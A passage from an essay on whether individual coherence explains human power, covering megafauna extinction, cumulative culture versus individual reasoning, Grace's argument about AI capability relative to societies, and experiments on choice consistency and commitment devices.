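Farming has since displaced wild animals on a larger scale than hunting did. *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies* cites an estimate that the total mass of large land mammals, including people and livestock, has more than quadrupled since before the great extinctions, from about 0.04 to 0.17 billion tonnes of carbon. It describes the earlier figure as very uncertain. People and their livestock account for the increase, since *Biomass distribution of sympatric mammals in a European temperate forest* reports that the mass of wild mammals has fallen.

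Scientists disagree about how much wild mammals weigh today. *Reply to Santini et al.* (Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) rejects an estimate of 55 million tonnes for 158 species because it implies unreasonably large populations. Even by that estimate, people alone would outweigh those species about seven times over. In rough terms, eight billion people averaging 50 kilograms, children included, weigh 400 million tonnes, and about 1.5 billion cattle averaging 300 kilograms would add another 450 million.

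Much of the displacement happened one field at a time. A farmer who cleared a wood to graze cattle also displaced the deer that lived there, whether or not he thought about them. Millions of others did the same for their own reasons, often while competing with one another for the land.

### How weak tendencies add up

The reasoning about the settler's good and bad days also applies to many people acting separately. Suppose that each of *n* acts changes some total, such as the area of cleared land, by a random amount with average μ and standard deviation σ. If the acts are independent, then

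expected total = nμ

standard deviation of the total = σ√n

The expected total effect grows in proportion to the number of acts, but the random variation grows only with the square root of that number. Suppose the effects follow a bell curve with a mean (μ) of 0.05 and a standard deviation (σ) of 1.

| Number of acts | Expected total | Standard deviation | Chance that the total is above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
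| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 52% |
| 100 | 5 | 10 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 32 | 94% |
| 10,000 | 500 | 100 | more than 99.99% |

A single act is barely better than a coin toss. After 10,000 acts, the expected total is five standard deviations above zero. The total is the same whether one person performs all the acts or 10,000 strangers perform one each.

Hunting is an even easier case, because a failed hunt did not replace the moa killed in earlier ones. A lazy or distracted hunter lost time and went without meat, so inconsistency could slow the moa's extinction but not reverse it.

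The model fails when the acts vary together. If every pair of acts has a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the total becomes

σ√(n(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

If 10,000 acts have a correlation of only 0.01 with one another, the standard deviation of their total is about 1,005, twice the expected total. The chance that the total is above zero falls to 69 per cent, the same as for 100 independent acts, and adding more acts barely raises it. A rumour, a fashion or a change in prices can create this kind of correlation by pushing many people the same way at once.

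People's efforts can also cancel out. If half the population drains marshes, with an average effect of 0.05, and the other half restores them, with an average effect of −0.05, the expected total is zero no matter how many people take part. The common tendency can even reverse. Svenning and colleagues report that since the early 1960s, as Europeans have become more tolerant of large animals, European bison numbers have grown by more than 16,000 per cent and wolf numbers by more than 1,800 per cent.

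Some tasks can't be done by adding up many people's separate efforts. If 10,000 people each made a slightly helpful change to the design of a bridge without consulting one another, the bridge would probably fall down, because its parts have to fit together. The builders need to coordinate with one another as well as share a tendency. Killing moa and clearing woodland require much less coordination, so they are poor evidence about what incoherent agents can build.

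### Victims that could not respond

The moa were also unusually easy to kill. Like many island animals, they were probably unafraid of people. Holdaway's team estimated that the extinction on the South Island took at most five moa generations, too little time for the birds to develop defences.

Africa kept most of its large mammals, even though people have hunted there for longer than anywhere else. One explanation is that the animals evolved alongside human hunters and adapted gradually. Sandom and colleagues mention others, including that disease may have kept human numbers down and that the most vulnerable African species may have died out earlier. If adaptation is the right explanation, even animals that cannot plan or organise can reduce the effect of human hunting, given enough time.

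Breeding speed matters too. People have been trying to kill rats for centuries, with far more hostility than the moa hunters needed to wipe out the moa, but rats breed quickly and are still widespread.

None of these animals could organise a defence. Inconsistency is more dangerous against an opponent who can, because one serious mistake can lose the contest. A chess player who avoids a serious blunder on 95 per cent of moves has only about a 13 per cent chance of getting through 40 moves without one, and a good opponent needs only one to win. The moa hunters could recover from their bad days because the moa couldn't exploit them. People have also conquered other people, who could exploit such lapses, so those conquests are better evidence of whether an inconsistent agent can win a contest.

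## Does human power come from individual minds or from accumulated culture?

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is a leading advocate of the view that human power comes mainly from cumulative culture, which is know-how that people pass on and improve over generations until no individual could invent it alone. The first people to land in New Zealand, for example, arrived with boats and hunting methods that none of them had invented. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) accept that people are probably cleverer than other animals, but argue that no one is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even a single habitat. If they are right, an AI system that matched one human mind would not necessarily have what made humans powerful.

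### Starving where others lived well

Sir John Franklin, an experienced Arctic traveller, set out in 1845 with two ships to find the Northwest Passage. He had a hand-picked crew, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island, in what is now northern Canada, and when food ran short the men tried to escape on foot. As Boyd recounts in *Culture*, all 129 died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. Yet Inuit had raised children in the region for at least 700 years, and the local name for the island's main harbour means "lots of fat".

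Getting that fat took a lot of know-how. In winter, an Inuit hunter looked for the breathing holes that seals keep open in the sea ice. He opened a hole with the end of his harpoon, smelled it to check that a seal still used it, and felt out its shape with a curved piece of antler. Then he laid a wisp of down over the opening and stood still, sometimes for hours, until the down moved. He also needed a harpoon with a detachable head, several layers of caribou-skin footwear, and, because there were no trees to burn, a stone lamp that burned seal fat.

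Franklin's men had about two years to learn all this and didn't. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen and his crew spent two winters on the island from 1903 and survived. Amundsen had the local Inuit teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dogs.

Franklin's expedition is imperfect evidence because lead from their food tins may have poisoned the men, and more than a hundred sailors needed far more seals than a small Inuit camp or Amundsen's handful of men. Boyd and colleagues have a better case in the Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland. An epidemic in the 1820s apparently killed many of their older members, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The survivors remembered kayaks, bows and fish spears but couldn't make them. Without these tools they could no longer hunt caribou, and they caught few fish from streams full of them. They were living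 in their own country and had strong reason to reinvent the tools, but they failed to do so. About 40 years later, Inuit migrants from Baffin Island brought the tools back. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population, which had been falling, began to rise.

### How a practice can improve without anyone understanding it

Bitter manioc, a root crop, contains cyanide. Cognition and Culture's *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?* reports that Tukanoan women in the Amazon spend about a quarter of their day removing it. The early steps, up to and including boiling, remove most of the cyanide. They also make the food less bitter and prevent sudden sickness, so a cook can tell that they work.

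The later steps are harder to explain. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* notes that cyanide does serious long-term harm even in amounts too small to taste. A cook who left out the last steps would save hours of work and notice nothing wrong, so her own reasoning would lead her to a worse recipe.

The full recipe could still have developed by a process like this:

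1. Households prepare manioc in slightly different ways. One leaves the mash to stand for longer, perhaps because the cook is busy.
2. Years later, the people in that household are a little healthier, though nobody knows why.
3. Young people copy households that seem to be doing well. They copy the whole routine, including the parts that make no difference.
4. The useful step becomes more common, while useless ones spread only by luck.
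5. The next generation starts with the better recipe, and another accident can improve it again.

Even a weak link between the step and good health is enough for the step to spread. Suppose that 1 household in 100 uses the extra step at first, and that 60 per cent of the households using it look healthy, compared with 40 per cent of the rest. If each generation copies only healthy-looking households, the ratio of users to non-users grows by half every generation. About 37 per cent of households use the step after 10 generations, and about 97 per cent after 20. These numbers are invented, but the step can spread this way without anyone knowing what cyanide is.

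Boyd and colleagues describe a design that was partly accidental. In 1824 a Greenland hunter, Jens Reimer, wanted to fire a gun from his kayak without veering off course. He tried fixing a wooden plate to the stern, like a ship's rudder, but it worked badly. Younger hunters copied him anyway, but they were embarrassed by their crude rudders and hid them below the waterline, where the plates turned out to steady the kayak well enough for shooting. In another example, food taboos lead Fijian women to avoid certain fish during pregnancy, which reduces poisoning, but the women give quite different explanations for the taboos.

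Young children seem suited to this kind of learning. When an adult opens a puzzle box using some unnecessary movements, children copy every movement, while chimpanzees mostly skip the unnecessary ones and reach the reward more efficiently. The chimpanzees' approach is better for puzzle boxes but would be worse for processing manioc. Copying everything also preserves bad practices, such as the Polar Inuit custom of burying tools with their owners, which they inherited the same way they inherited the tools.

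### Toddlers and apes take the same tests

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Herrmann, Call and colleagues tested whether children start life with better general intelligence than apes or mainly with better skills for learning from others. They gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees in African sanctuaries and 32 orangutans in Indonesia. The children could talk but were years away from school. Ten tasks concerned the physical world, such as keeping track of a hidden reward, and six were social, such as following someone's gaze. If humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have done better than the apes on both kinds of task.

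| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Judging amounts after more is added | 64 | 69 | 61 |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Copying a solution after watching it | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Working out what someone was trying to do | 85 | 59 | 56 |
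| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72 | 74 | 73 |

The children scored highest on every social task except gesturing, but on the physical tasks they did about as well as the chimpanzees overall. Herrmann and colleagues take this pattern as strong support for the idea that humans have evolved special skills for taking part in a culture.

The tie between children and chimpanzees on physical tasks is weaker evidence than it looks. Children beat chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about cause and effect, and the chimpanzees caught up only through the stick task, which consisted of a single trial. Without that task, the children would average about 80 per cent on cause and effect and the chimpanzees about 63. Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge that humans may specialise in understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's thoughts. The children's lead on social tasks also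 depends heavily on one task, copying, which makes up a third of the social score. Without it, their lead over the chimpanzees falls from 38 percentage points to 20, which is still large.

The tests may also be too coarse to detect differences in physical reasoning. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, gave them to 18 macaques and baboons and were surprised to find that the monkeys did about as well as apes. Age is another problem, because the children were toddlers and the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. The comparison between them is good evidence that children learn from others unusually well before they have any schooling, but it can't show how far an adult's own reasoning goes.

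### The case for individual reasoning

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), gives individual reasoning a larger part. Plants and animals evolve their defences over many generations, but a person can think of a way round them within a lifetime, often within a day, so the prey can't evolve fast enough to keep up. Pinker thinks this explains why large animals died out when people first reached new places. The extinction of the moa fits this explanation, since the first settlers could not have inherited advice about hunting them.

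Pinker's example is an armadillo hunt among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, which the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon described. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by the insects around its entrance, filled it with smoke, blocked the other exits and listened at the ground for movement. After they had dug several holes without success, one man tied a knot in a vine and twirled it down the burrow. The others heard where the knot was, dug there and found the armadillo. Pinker says the hunters inherited some of this knowledge and improvised the rest.

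He accepts that culture matters, and argues that language, cooperation and reasoning evolved together, each making the others more valuable. Boyd and colleagues agree that flexible thinking is important. They disagree with him about whether know-how improves mostly because people understand why a technique works and pass on that understanding, or mostly because they copy successful people. Speed of feedback may explain why each side has good examples. The man with the vine learned within minutes whether his idea had worked, but a cook who left cyanide in the manioc might not find out for years.

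Some of Pinker's allies add that copying helps everyone because it spreads the effort of a discovery over many people. Boyd and colleagues reply that saving effort by copying is not enough to make a population better off. Suppose knowing the right way to hunt is worth 10 and working it out takes effort equal to 3, so a person who works it out gains 7. A copier avoids that effort and gains 10 if the copied method still suits local conditions. Copiers do very well while they are rare, so copying spreads. But then copiers increasingly copy other copiers, and more of their methods are out of date. Once only 70 per cent of the copied methods are right, copiers also gain 7 on average, so copying stops spreading and the population is no better off than if nobody had copied.

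Copying raises the average only if it also helps people produce better methods. It could do so if they copy only when their own evidence is poor, make small improvements to what they copy, or choose successful people to copy. All of these take some individual judgement, though much less than inventing a kayak. *Representational capacity shapes both the “whether” and “how” of social learning* reaches a similar result with a model in which social learning becomes established only among agents of middling ability, because the least able have nothing worth copying and the most able hardly need to copy.

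### The dispute over Tasmania

If people depend on copying, group size might also matter, because a larger group is more likely to include an exceptional learner. Henrich made this argument about Tasmania in 2004. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, and on one reading of the archaeology, its people's technology then slowly became simpler.

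In his model, each young person tries to copy the most skilled elder. Most copies are worse than the original, but now and then a pupil equals or surpasses the teacher. If each pupil has a chance p of doing so, the chance that none of n pupils does is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1 per cent, a group of 50 pupils has a 61 per cent chance of losing ground in a generation. For 1,000 pupils the chance is about 1 in 23,000. The small group will therefore tend to lose skills over the centuries, even if its members are just as clever. (This is a simplified version with invented numbers.)

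*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) rejects Henrich's argument linking population size to skill. Studies of small societies suggest that children learn mostly from their parents, not from the best expert available, and when children in Henrich's model learn from their parents, the link disappears. The model also treats skill as fixed, although people can practise more. And a group that gets worse at fishing with nets might trade, store more food or accept a smaller catch, rather than switch to simpler hand lines as Henrich assumes it would.

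The archaeology is also disputed. Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016) calls the Tasmanian record "at odds" with models that link cultural complexity to population size. Tasmanians did lose simple bone tools, but *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* points out that they were making canoes, clothes and stone tools, which are more complex. The same paper reports an experiment in which people made paper planes after seeing earlier participants' designs. Those who learned from one predecessor improved over the generations, while those who learned from two or four did not, perhaps because they had too much to remember. But people working alone improved about as much as those with one predecessor, so making paper planes may be too simple to test how people accumulate knowledge that no individual could invent.

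Some evidence also supports Henrich, including earlier work by two of his 2016 critics, Vaesen and Collard. In *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, Vaesen (2012) tested Henrich's model under more cautious assumptions and found that it largely held up. In *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013) compared 40 farming and herding groups and found that larger populations had more varied and more complex tools. The effect of population size remains unsettled. But people can depend on inherited know-how whether or not a larger population produces more of it, so the case for cumulative culture holds even if Henrich is wrong about Tasmania.

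### One person is the wrong yardstick

Grace applies this reasoning to AI by comparing Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an average American today. Bob can do far more than Alice, yet a genius alive now lives much as he does. Grace therefore objects to a common way of introducing AI risk, which says that humans defeated other species by being more intelligent, so anything more intelligent will defeat humans. A machine only as clever as one person, without a society's help, should do about as well as Alice. To be as powerful as humans are, it would have to match what whole societies can do.

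Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years to build the atomic bomb, even with John von Neumann, one of the cleverest people of his century, among them. A machine somewhat cleverer than von Neumann might speed up a particular project a good deal, but Grace sees no reason to expect it to out-invent everyone else combined. She adds that a machine twice as clever as any person would not have technology twice as good, because it could only buy a larger share of existing technology.

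This does not make her confident that AI systems will be weak. She guesses that they will absorb shared knowledge and coordinate better than people, which could put them in an even stronger position than the usual argument implies. She is less sure that they will have access to everything people learn, since some of it lies in customs and in the design of factories.

Alice and Bob both have human brains, so comparing them shows how much culture adds when minds are roughly equal, but tells us little about a mind far better than any human's. Larger differences in ability clearly matter. Boyd and colleagues note that people have tried hard to raise chimpanzees as humans and have failed. An AI system as far above people as people are above chimpanzees might not need much of human culture, though nobody has evidence about such a system.

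### Know-how and shared goals

Culture might make people more capable by giving them know-how, or more coherent by giving them shared norms and goals that help them persist and coordinate. The scaffolding reading is a claim about coherence, so it depends on culture supplying those norms and goals, but most of the evidence here is about know-how.

Franklin's expedition had officers, orders and a shared destination, so it probably didn't lack coordination. Its men starved because they didn't know how to hunt seals. Likewise, Bob can do far more than Alice, but he may break his resolutions just as often. In Sohl-Dickstein's rough formula, culture has greatly increased Bob's capability without necessarily changing the fraction of it that he applies coherently. That fits the sufficiency reading at least as well, since it suggests that people can become powerful without becoming more consistent.

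Know-how and coherence are partly connected, however. A fixed recipe can make a cook more persistent, because she doesn't have to decide every day whether the last step is worth doing. Inuit seal hunters watched many holes as a team, which makes most sense if those who caught nothing could expect a share of the meat. Cooperation may have come before much of the know-how. In *The origins of human cumulative culture*, Migliano and Vinicius (2022) argue that foragers created the conditions for cumulative culture to evolve by living with unrelated people and moving between camps. Pinker traces cooperation between unrelated people partly to emotions such as guilt, gratitude and anger at cheats, which he regards as evolved features of individual minds. If so, culture did not supply all of a group's coherence.

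Grace also treats coordination as a separate source of Bob's power. Alice might occasionally attend a large meeting of several tribes, while Bob has banks and instant messaging, and can deal with strangers on the other side of the world. These tools work even when the people using them are inconsistent, so a society can become much better coordinated without its members becoming more consistent.

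## What do reflection, writing and commitment devices add to a person's consistency?

Banks and messaging help inconsistent people work together, but people also use tools to try to make themselves more consistent. Someone can think a choice over, write down what she means to do, or arrange to lose money if she doesn't do it. If these aids work well, people in ordinary life may be much more coherent than students choosing between gambles in a laboratory.

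### Second thoughts

In 1952 the economist Maurice Allais put some choices to Leonard Savage, a statistician who was developing a theory of rational choice. A well-known version uses a lottery with 100 tickets. The player chooses between A and B, and then between C and D.

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
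| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A, because it makes them rich for certain, and then choose D. But tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. On the other tickets, the two choices are identical. According to Savage's sure-thing principle, circumstances in which two options turn out the same should not affect the choice between them, so anyone who picks A should also pick C. Savage broke his own principle when Allais questioned him, but later changed his answer and wrote that he had "corrected an error". Allais thought there was no error, since a prudent person can reasonably give something up for certainty, which only A offers.

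Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would side with Savage after some thought. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), they had 29 people make choices like these and then read an argument against what they had chosen, Savage's if they had broken the principle and Allais's if they had followed it. Most broke the principle when they chose again.

The stakes were imaginary and the group was small, but the results were much the same when 147 people later went through a similar procedure for real money. At first, 60 of them broke the principle, and 32 of those followed it after reading Savage's argument. However, 33 of the 87 who had followed the principle broke it after reading Allais's argument, so the number of violations went from 60 to 61. Reflection did change which violations people made. At first, choosing A with D was about as common as choosing B with C, which nobody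 has a good argument for. Afterwards, 50 of the 61 violations were A with D, the kind Allais defended. People's choices fitted the available arguments better, but were no closer to Savage's theory.

Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, got a result more favourable to Savage by asking people in advance which rules they wanted to follow. They offered 110 people, mostly students, six rules of rational choice, including transitivity, which forbids circular choices. Accepting a rule meant letting it determine a real choice between bets. About 85 per cent accepted each rule, while only about 10 per cent accepted reversed versions of these rules.

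Accepting a rule did not help people follow it. When later choosing between bets, people who had accepted a rule broke it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had not, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers then showed each person the rule next to the bets that broke it. People could change their bets, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

| Rule | Conflicts | Changed bets to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other changes |
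|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six sensible rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% | 12% |
| Prefer a bet with better chances at every prize level | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% | 1% |
| Reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% | 11% |

People resolved about half the conflicts between their bets and the rule by changing their bets. Some of this may be obedience, since they also changed their bets to fit a reversed rule in 20 per cent of cases. In a follow-up with 500 people online, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested a single rule closely related to the sure-thing principle. People changed their bets to fit the rule in 31 per cent of conflicts, and equally often to fit its reverse. Those who scored above average on a test of careful thinking were about as likely to drop the sensible rule as to change their bets, while lower scorers were twice as likely to change their bets.

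Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people. They concluded that people regard their violations as mistakes for only two of the six rules. These are transitivity and the rule that removing an option you didn't want should not change your choice. They suggest that people may fail to recognise violations of the harder rules even when someone points them out.

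Choice consistency requires both of those rules, and also requires people to make the same choice whenever a question comes up again. Bayle and colleagues found no evidence that people regard breaking this last rule as a mistake. The experimental method also matters, because most people will accept a sensible rule in the abstract when nobody argues against it. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts experiments that teach a rule in the abstract with those that confront people directly.

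Reflection also takes effort. In a version of the experiment where people had to pay $1 to make their own choices, they accepted more rules and so had more conflicts to sort out. They left 33 per cent of conflicts alone at the first opportunity and 65 per cent at the last.

### Why a slightly incoherent agent would want to change

Grace has asked why a slightly incoherent agent should become more coherent. Suppose a man would sell an apple for $1 and would also pay $2 for one. He sells his apple, buys it back and is $1 poorer. He could conclude that he lost the dollar for nothing but, having approved of both trades, he could equally well conclude that losing it was fine. Grace argues that his values treat $1 and $2 as worth the same, and that this confusion spreads to anything he would trade for apples or money. He can't use values like that to judge that more coherent values would be better.

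Grace has the impression that people become more coherent over time, and she wants to know what pushes them that way. One possible answer is that people have opinions about rules as well as about particular things like apples. Someone who wants a rule against circular choices has a reason to break a circle, even if her preferences within it give her none. But the rule doesn't determine where she should break it. If she prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, reversing any one of these preferences will break the circle, so two people could start with the same circle and end up with different rankings.

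This answer relies on a fact about people that may not be true of other agents. Some people are exceptions too, such as the two students who refused to resolve their contradictions for Lichtenstein and Slovic.

### Why plans fail

Thinking again can help a person resolve a contradiction between two choices on the same screen. But many everyday failures happen when a person makes a sensible plan and then abandons it. Economists often explain these failures by supposing that people give extra weight to whatever happens today.

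Suppose a woman can do a task that carries a burden of 6 on the day she does it and brings her a benefit of 10 the day after. She gives half weight to anything that happens later than today.

| When she considers it | Cost of the effort | Value of the reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The day before | −3 | +5 | +2 |
| On the day | −6 | +5 | −1 |

The day before, both the effort and the reward lie in the future, so she counts each at half its value and the plan looks worthwhile. On the day, she counts the effort in full but the reward still at half, so she puts the task off. If she can try again the next day, she will make the same plan and abandon it again.

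Plans fail in this way only when people discount more for the wait from today to tomorrow than for the wait from tomorrow to the day after. Impatience alone does not cause it. If she halved the value of things for every day she had to wait, the plan would be worth −3 + 2.5 = −0.5 the day before and −6 + 5 = −1 on the day, so she would never make a plan that she could then break.

Now suppose that, the day before, she gives a friend a deposit of 3. The friend returns it with the reward if she makes the effort, and otherwise keeps it. On the day, the effort is worth

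−6 + (10 + 3)/2 = +0.5

so she goes ahead. The deposit has to be more than 2 to tip the balance. But handing it over also costs her something the day before, when the whole arrangement is worth

−3 + (−6 + 10 + 3)/2 = +0.5

She would refuse to hand over a deposit of more than 4, because this total would then be negative. The impatience that ruins her plans therefore also limits how firmly she will bind herself.

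She also has to know her own weakness. If she expects to carry out the plan anyway, it looks worth 2 without a deposit, so a deposit seems pointless. Underestimating her weakness may be worse than not knowing about it. Suppose she thinks that, on the day, she will give later outcomes a weight of 0.6, when she will really give them 0.5. She then expects a deposit of 1 to be enough, because −6 + 0.6 × 11 = +0.6. But with a weight of 0.5, the effort will be worth −6 + 11/2 = −0.5, so she will abandon the plan and lose her deposit as well.

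### Intentions as settled questions

The woman in this example does the sum again on the day. The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), argued that people form intentions partly so that they don't have to. On his account, an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone who intends to take the early train on Friday has settled that question and can move on to when to set the alarm and who will take the children to school. She also stops considering options that clash with the train, like a late dinner on Thursday. Both she and other people can then rely on her plan.

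Bratman explains persistence by saying that people don't reconsider a decision unless something important changes. They have limited time to think, and constant reconsideration would undo much of their earlier planning. If the woman treats the effort as settled, she never works out that it is worth −1 today.

Intentions also help the different parts of a person work together, since her separate plans have to fit into the same week. But nothing outside her enforces them, so making plans helps a lot if she usually sticks to her decisions and very little if she reconsiders them at the first discomfort. A commitment device helps in the second case by changing the options she has when she reconsiders, or their consequences.

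### Commitment devices in the field

Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, tested a commitment device with a small rural bank in the Philippines. Customers could open an account that stopped them from withdrawing money until they reached a date or a savings total they had chosen. It paid the same 4 per cent interest as an ordinary account, so the restriction was the only reason to prefer it. The researchers randomly assigned customers to receive a visit offering the account, a visit that only encouraged them to save, or no visit.

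Of the 710 people who got the offer, 202 opened an account. After a year, average savings had grown by 411 pesos (about $8) more in the group assigned to the offer than in the group with no visit. That difference was 81 per cent of what people had been saving at the start. The average covers all 842 people assigned to the offer, including those who never opened an account. If all the extra saving came from the 202 who did, they each saved about 1,700 pesos more.

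Women whose survey answers suggested they were impatient about today but patient about the future were more likely to open an account. The pattern was similar for men but not statistically significant. This fits the idea that some people know their plans will fail and want help.

The account did not force anyone to pay money in. After twelve months, about half of the customers had deposited money, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation. Most also bought a locked savings box, and only the bank had the key. The box was easy to break, so Ashraf and colleagues regard it as mainly a psychological barrier. The bank also offered automatic transfers, which would have made saving almost effortless, but only two of the 202 customers signed up.

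Save More Tomorrow, a plan that Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi described in a 2004 paper, automates saving. American employees agreed in advance to put part of their future pay rises into a pension. Signing up cost them nothing that day, and they could leave at any time, but most stayed. Ashraf and colleagues report that members went from saving 3.5 per cent of their income to 13.6 per cent over 40 months. Employees chose whether to join, however, so some of the increase may be due to the kind of people who joined.

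Later estimates of the effect of automatic saving are much smaller. James Choi and colleagues, in *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), studied nine American workplace pension plans over a longer period. Some of the plans raised employees' contributions each year unless they opted out. Many employees opted out, many changed jobs, and many of those who left withdrew their savings. After allowing for this, the researchers estimated that automatic increases raised long-run saving by only about 0.3 per cent of income, and automatic enrolment by about 0.6 per cent. These employees had not volunteered as Thaler and Benartzi's had, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, a plan that raises saving over three years in one job may raise it much less over a working life.

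A commitment can also leave people worse off. In *When Commitment Fails* (2020), Anett John offered people in the Philippines a savings contract that required regular payments and let them choose their own penalty for missed payments. Average savings rose considerably, but 55 per cent of those who signed broke the contract. John's preferred explanation is that they chose penalties too small to overcome their self-control problems. People who understood their self-control problems better were less likely to sign, and less likely to break the contract if they did.

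### If-then plans

A simpler aid is to decide in advance exactly when to act. Instead of just resolving to exercise more, a person might plan, "If it is Tuesday and I have finished work, then I will go to the pool." Noticing that cue is meant to prompt the action, so the person has less need to remember it or decide again.

Peter Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran reviewed 94 tests of such plans in 2006 and found an average benefit of 0.65 standard deviations. If results follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person with a plan would do better than a randomly chosen person without one about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if plans made no difference. Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer reviewed 642 tests in *The When and How of Planning* (2024) and found average benefits of 0.27 to 0.66 standard deviations, depending on the kind of outcome. At 0.27, the person with a plan would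 do better about 58 per cent of the time.

Large trials outside the laboratory have had mixed results. Katherine Milkman and colleagues (2011) studied employees whose company offered free flu vaccinations. Of those who got an ordinary reminder, 33 per cent got vaccinated. Adding a space to write down a date and time raised this by about 4 percentage points, while a space for the date alone made no clear difference. In *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions* (2018), Mariana Carrera and colleagues asked gym members to plan their visits in detail and found no effect on how often they went.

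The difference between getting vaccinated and exercising regularly may explain this. A vaccination takes one visit, and people who want one mostly need to remember it and find the time. Regular exercise requires people to overcome the same reluctance every week, and a plan that only reminds them to go doesn't change how they weigh the effort against the benefit that day.

### Writing and accounts

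The flu reminder also relied on writing, which may be the most widely used of these aids. A written plan doesn't fade or change with its author's mood. Written records also let people notice contradictions they would otherwise miss. The shopper who contradicted herself between Monday and Tuesday might never have known without her receipts. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, people could repair their choices only because a computer had recorded them and put the conflicting ones side by side.

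In *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?* (2016), Benjamin Harkin and colleagues reviewed 138 experiments that prompted people to track their progress towards a goal. Tracking improved goal attainment by an average of 0.40 standard deviations, and it helped more when people physically recorded their progress or reported it publicly. Writing progress down therefore seems to help more than only keeping it in mind, although a person still has to keep the record up to date.

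Officials in southern Mesopotamia used writing to hold people to their obligations in about the 21st century BC. In *Hard Work: Where Will It Get You?* (1991), Robert Englund described clay tablets that recorded the labour owed by teams of state workers. Scribes subtracted the days a foreman's team had worked from the days he owed, and carried any shortfall into the next account. As an invented example, a foreman with 20 workers might owe 600 days of work for a 30-day month. If his team did 570, he would start the next month owing an extra 30 days.

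An official relying on memory might forget those 30 days or let a friend off. Once the days were recorded on a tablet, his successor could demand them too, and the authorities could pursue a foreman's debt after he died. The demand could therefore outlast the attention, or the life, of anyone involved. But the tablet was useful only because someone kept it honestly and someone else had the power to collect.

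### How much consistency the aids require

All these aids need some consistency to begin with, but often much less than they produce. Suppose a woman is in the mood to save on only one day in ten, independently of how she felt the day before. Left to herself, she saves on one day in ten. If she can sign up for automatic, irreversible saving on any day she likes, the chance that she will have done so within 30 days is

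1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 0.96

A person then has to choose well on only one day instead of hundreds. Most real devices are weaker, because people can leave, stop paying in or break the box. The Philippine customers still had to take their money to the bank, and the gym members still had to go to the gym. Many people also never used the aids. About seven in ten of those offered a locked account did not open one, although some of them may have had no trouble saving.

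The more reliable devices tend to depend on other people. A bank held the money, an employer deducted the pension contributions, and officials enforced the labour debts. This supports part of the scaffolding reading, since people get some persistence from arrangements outside their own minds. Firms and states have rules that do this on a larger scale, and AI agents can already keep notes and plans. But the measured effects on individuals are mostly modest, so people who use these aids remain far from perfectly consistent. Reflection is also unlikely to be the main source of human coherence, since people left more than a third of conflicts unresolved even in a quiet laboratory with the contradiction on screen.

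These aids serve bad goals as well as good ones. A man may be in the mood for revenge on only one day in ten, as the woman is for saving. If he swears in front of his village to avenge his brother, he risks his reputation by backing out, and his neighbours may hold him to his word long after he would rather drop the matter.

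## Do more consistent people gain more wealth and power?

If coherence makes people powerful, more coherent people should tend to become richer and more influential than others. Researchers have tested this for choice consistency and persistence. People who score higher on either do somewhat better on average, but the differences are small compared with the gaps between rich and poor.

### Consistent choosers in the Netherlands

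The shopper who contradicted herself over tea and rice scored 0.8 on the efficiency index, where 1 means perfect consistency. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013) calculated this index for 1,182 Dutch adults and compared it with their households' wealth. The participants came from an online survey panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population.

In each of 25 rounds, a person divided points between two accounts, knowing that the computer would pick one account at random and count only the points in it. The tradeoff between the accounts changed from round to round. In one round, for example, a person might be able to put 100 points in the first account, 50 in the second, or some mixture. A very cautious person would put the same number in each account, and a bold one would put everything in the account that allowed more points. Both could score 1 if each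 stuck to their own approach. At the end, the computer picked one round and paid 25 cents for each point earned in it.

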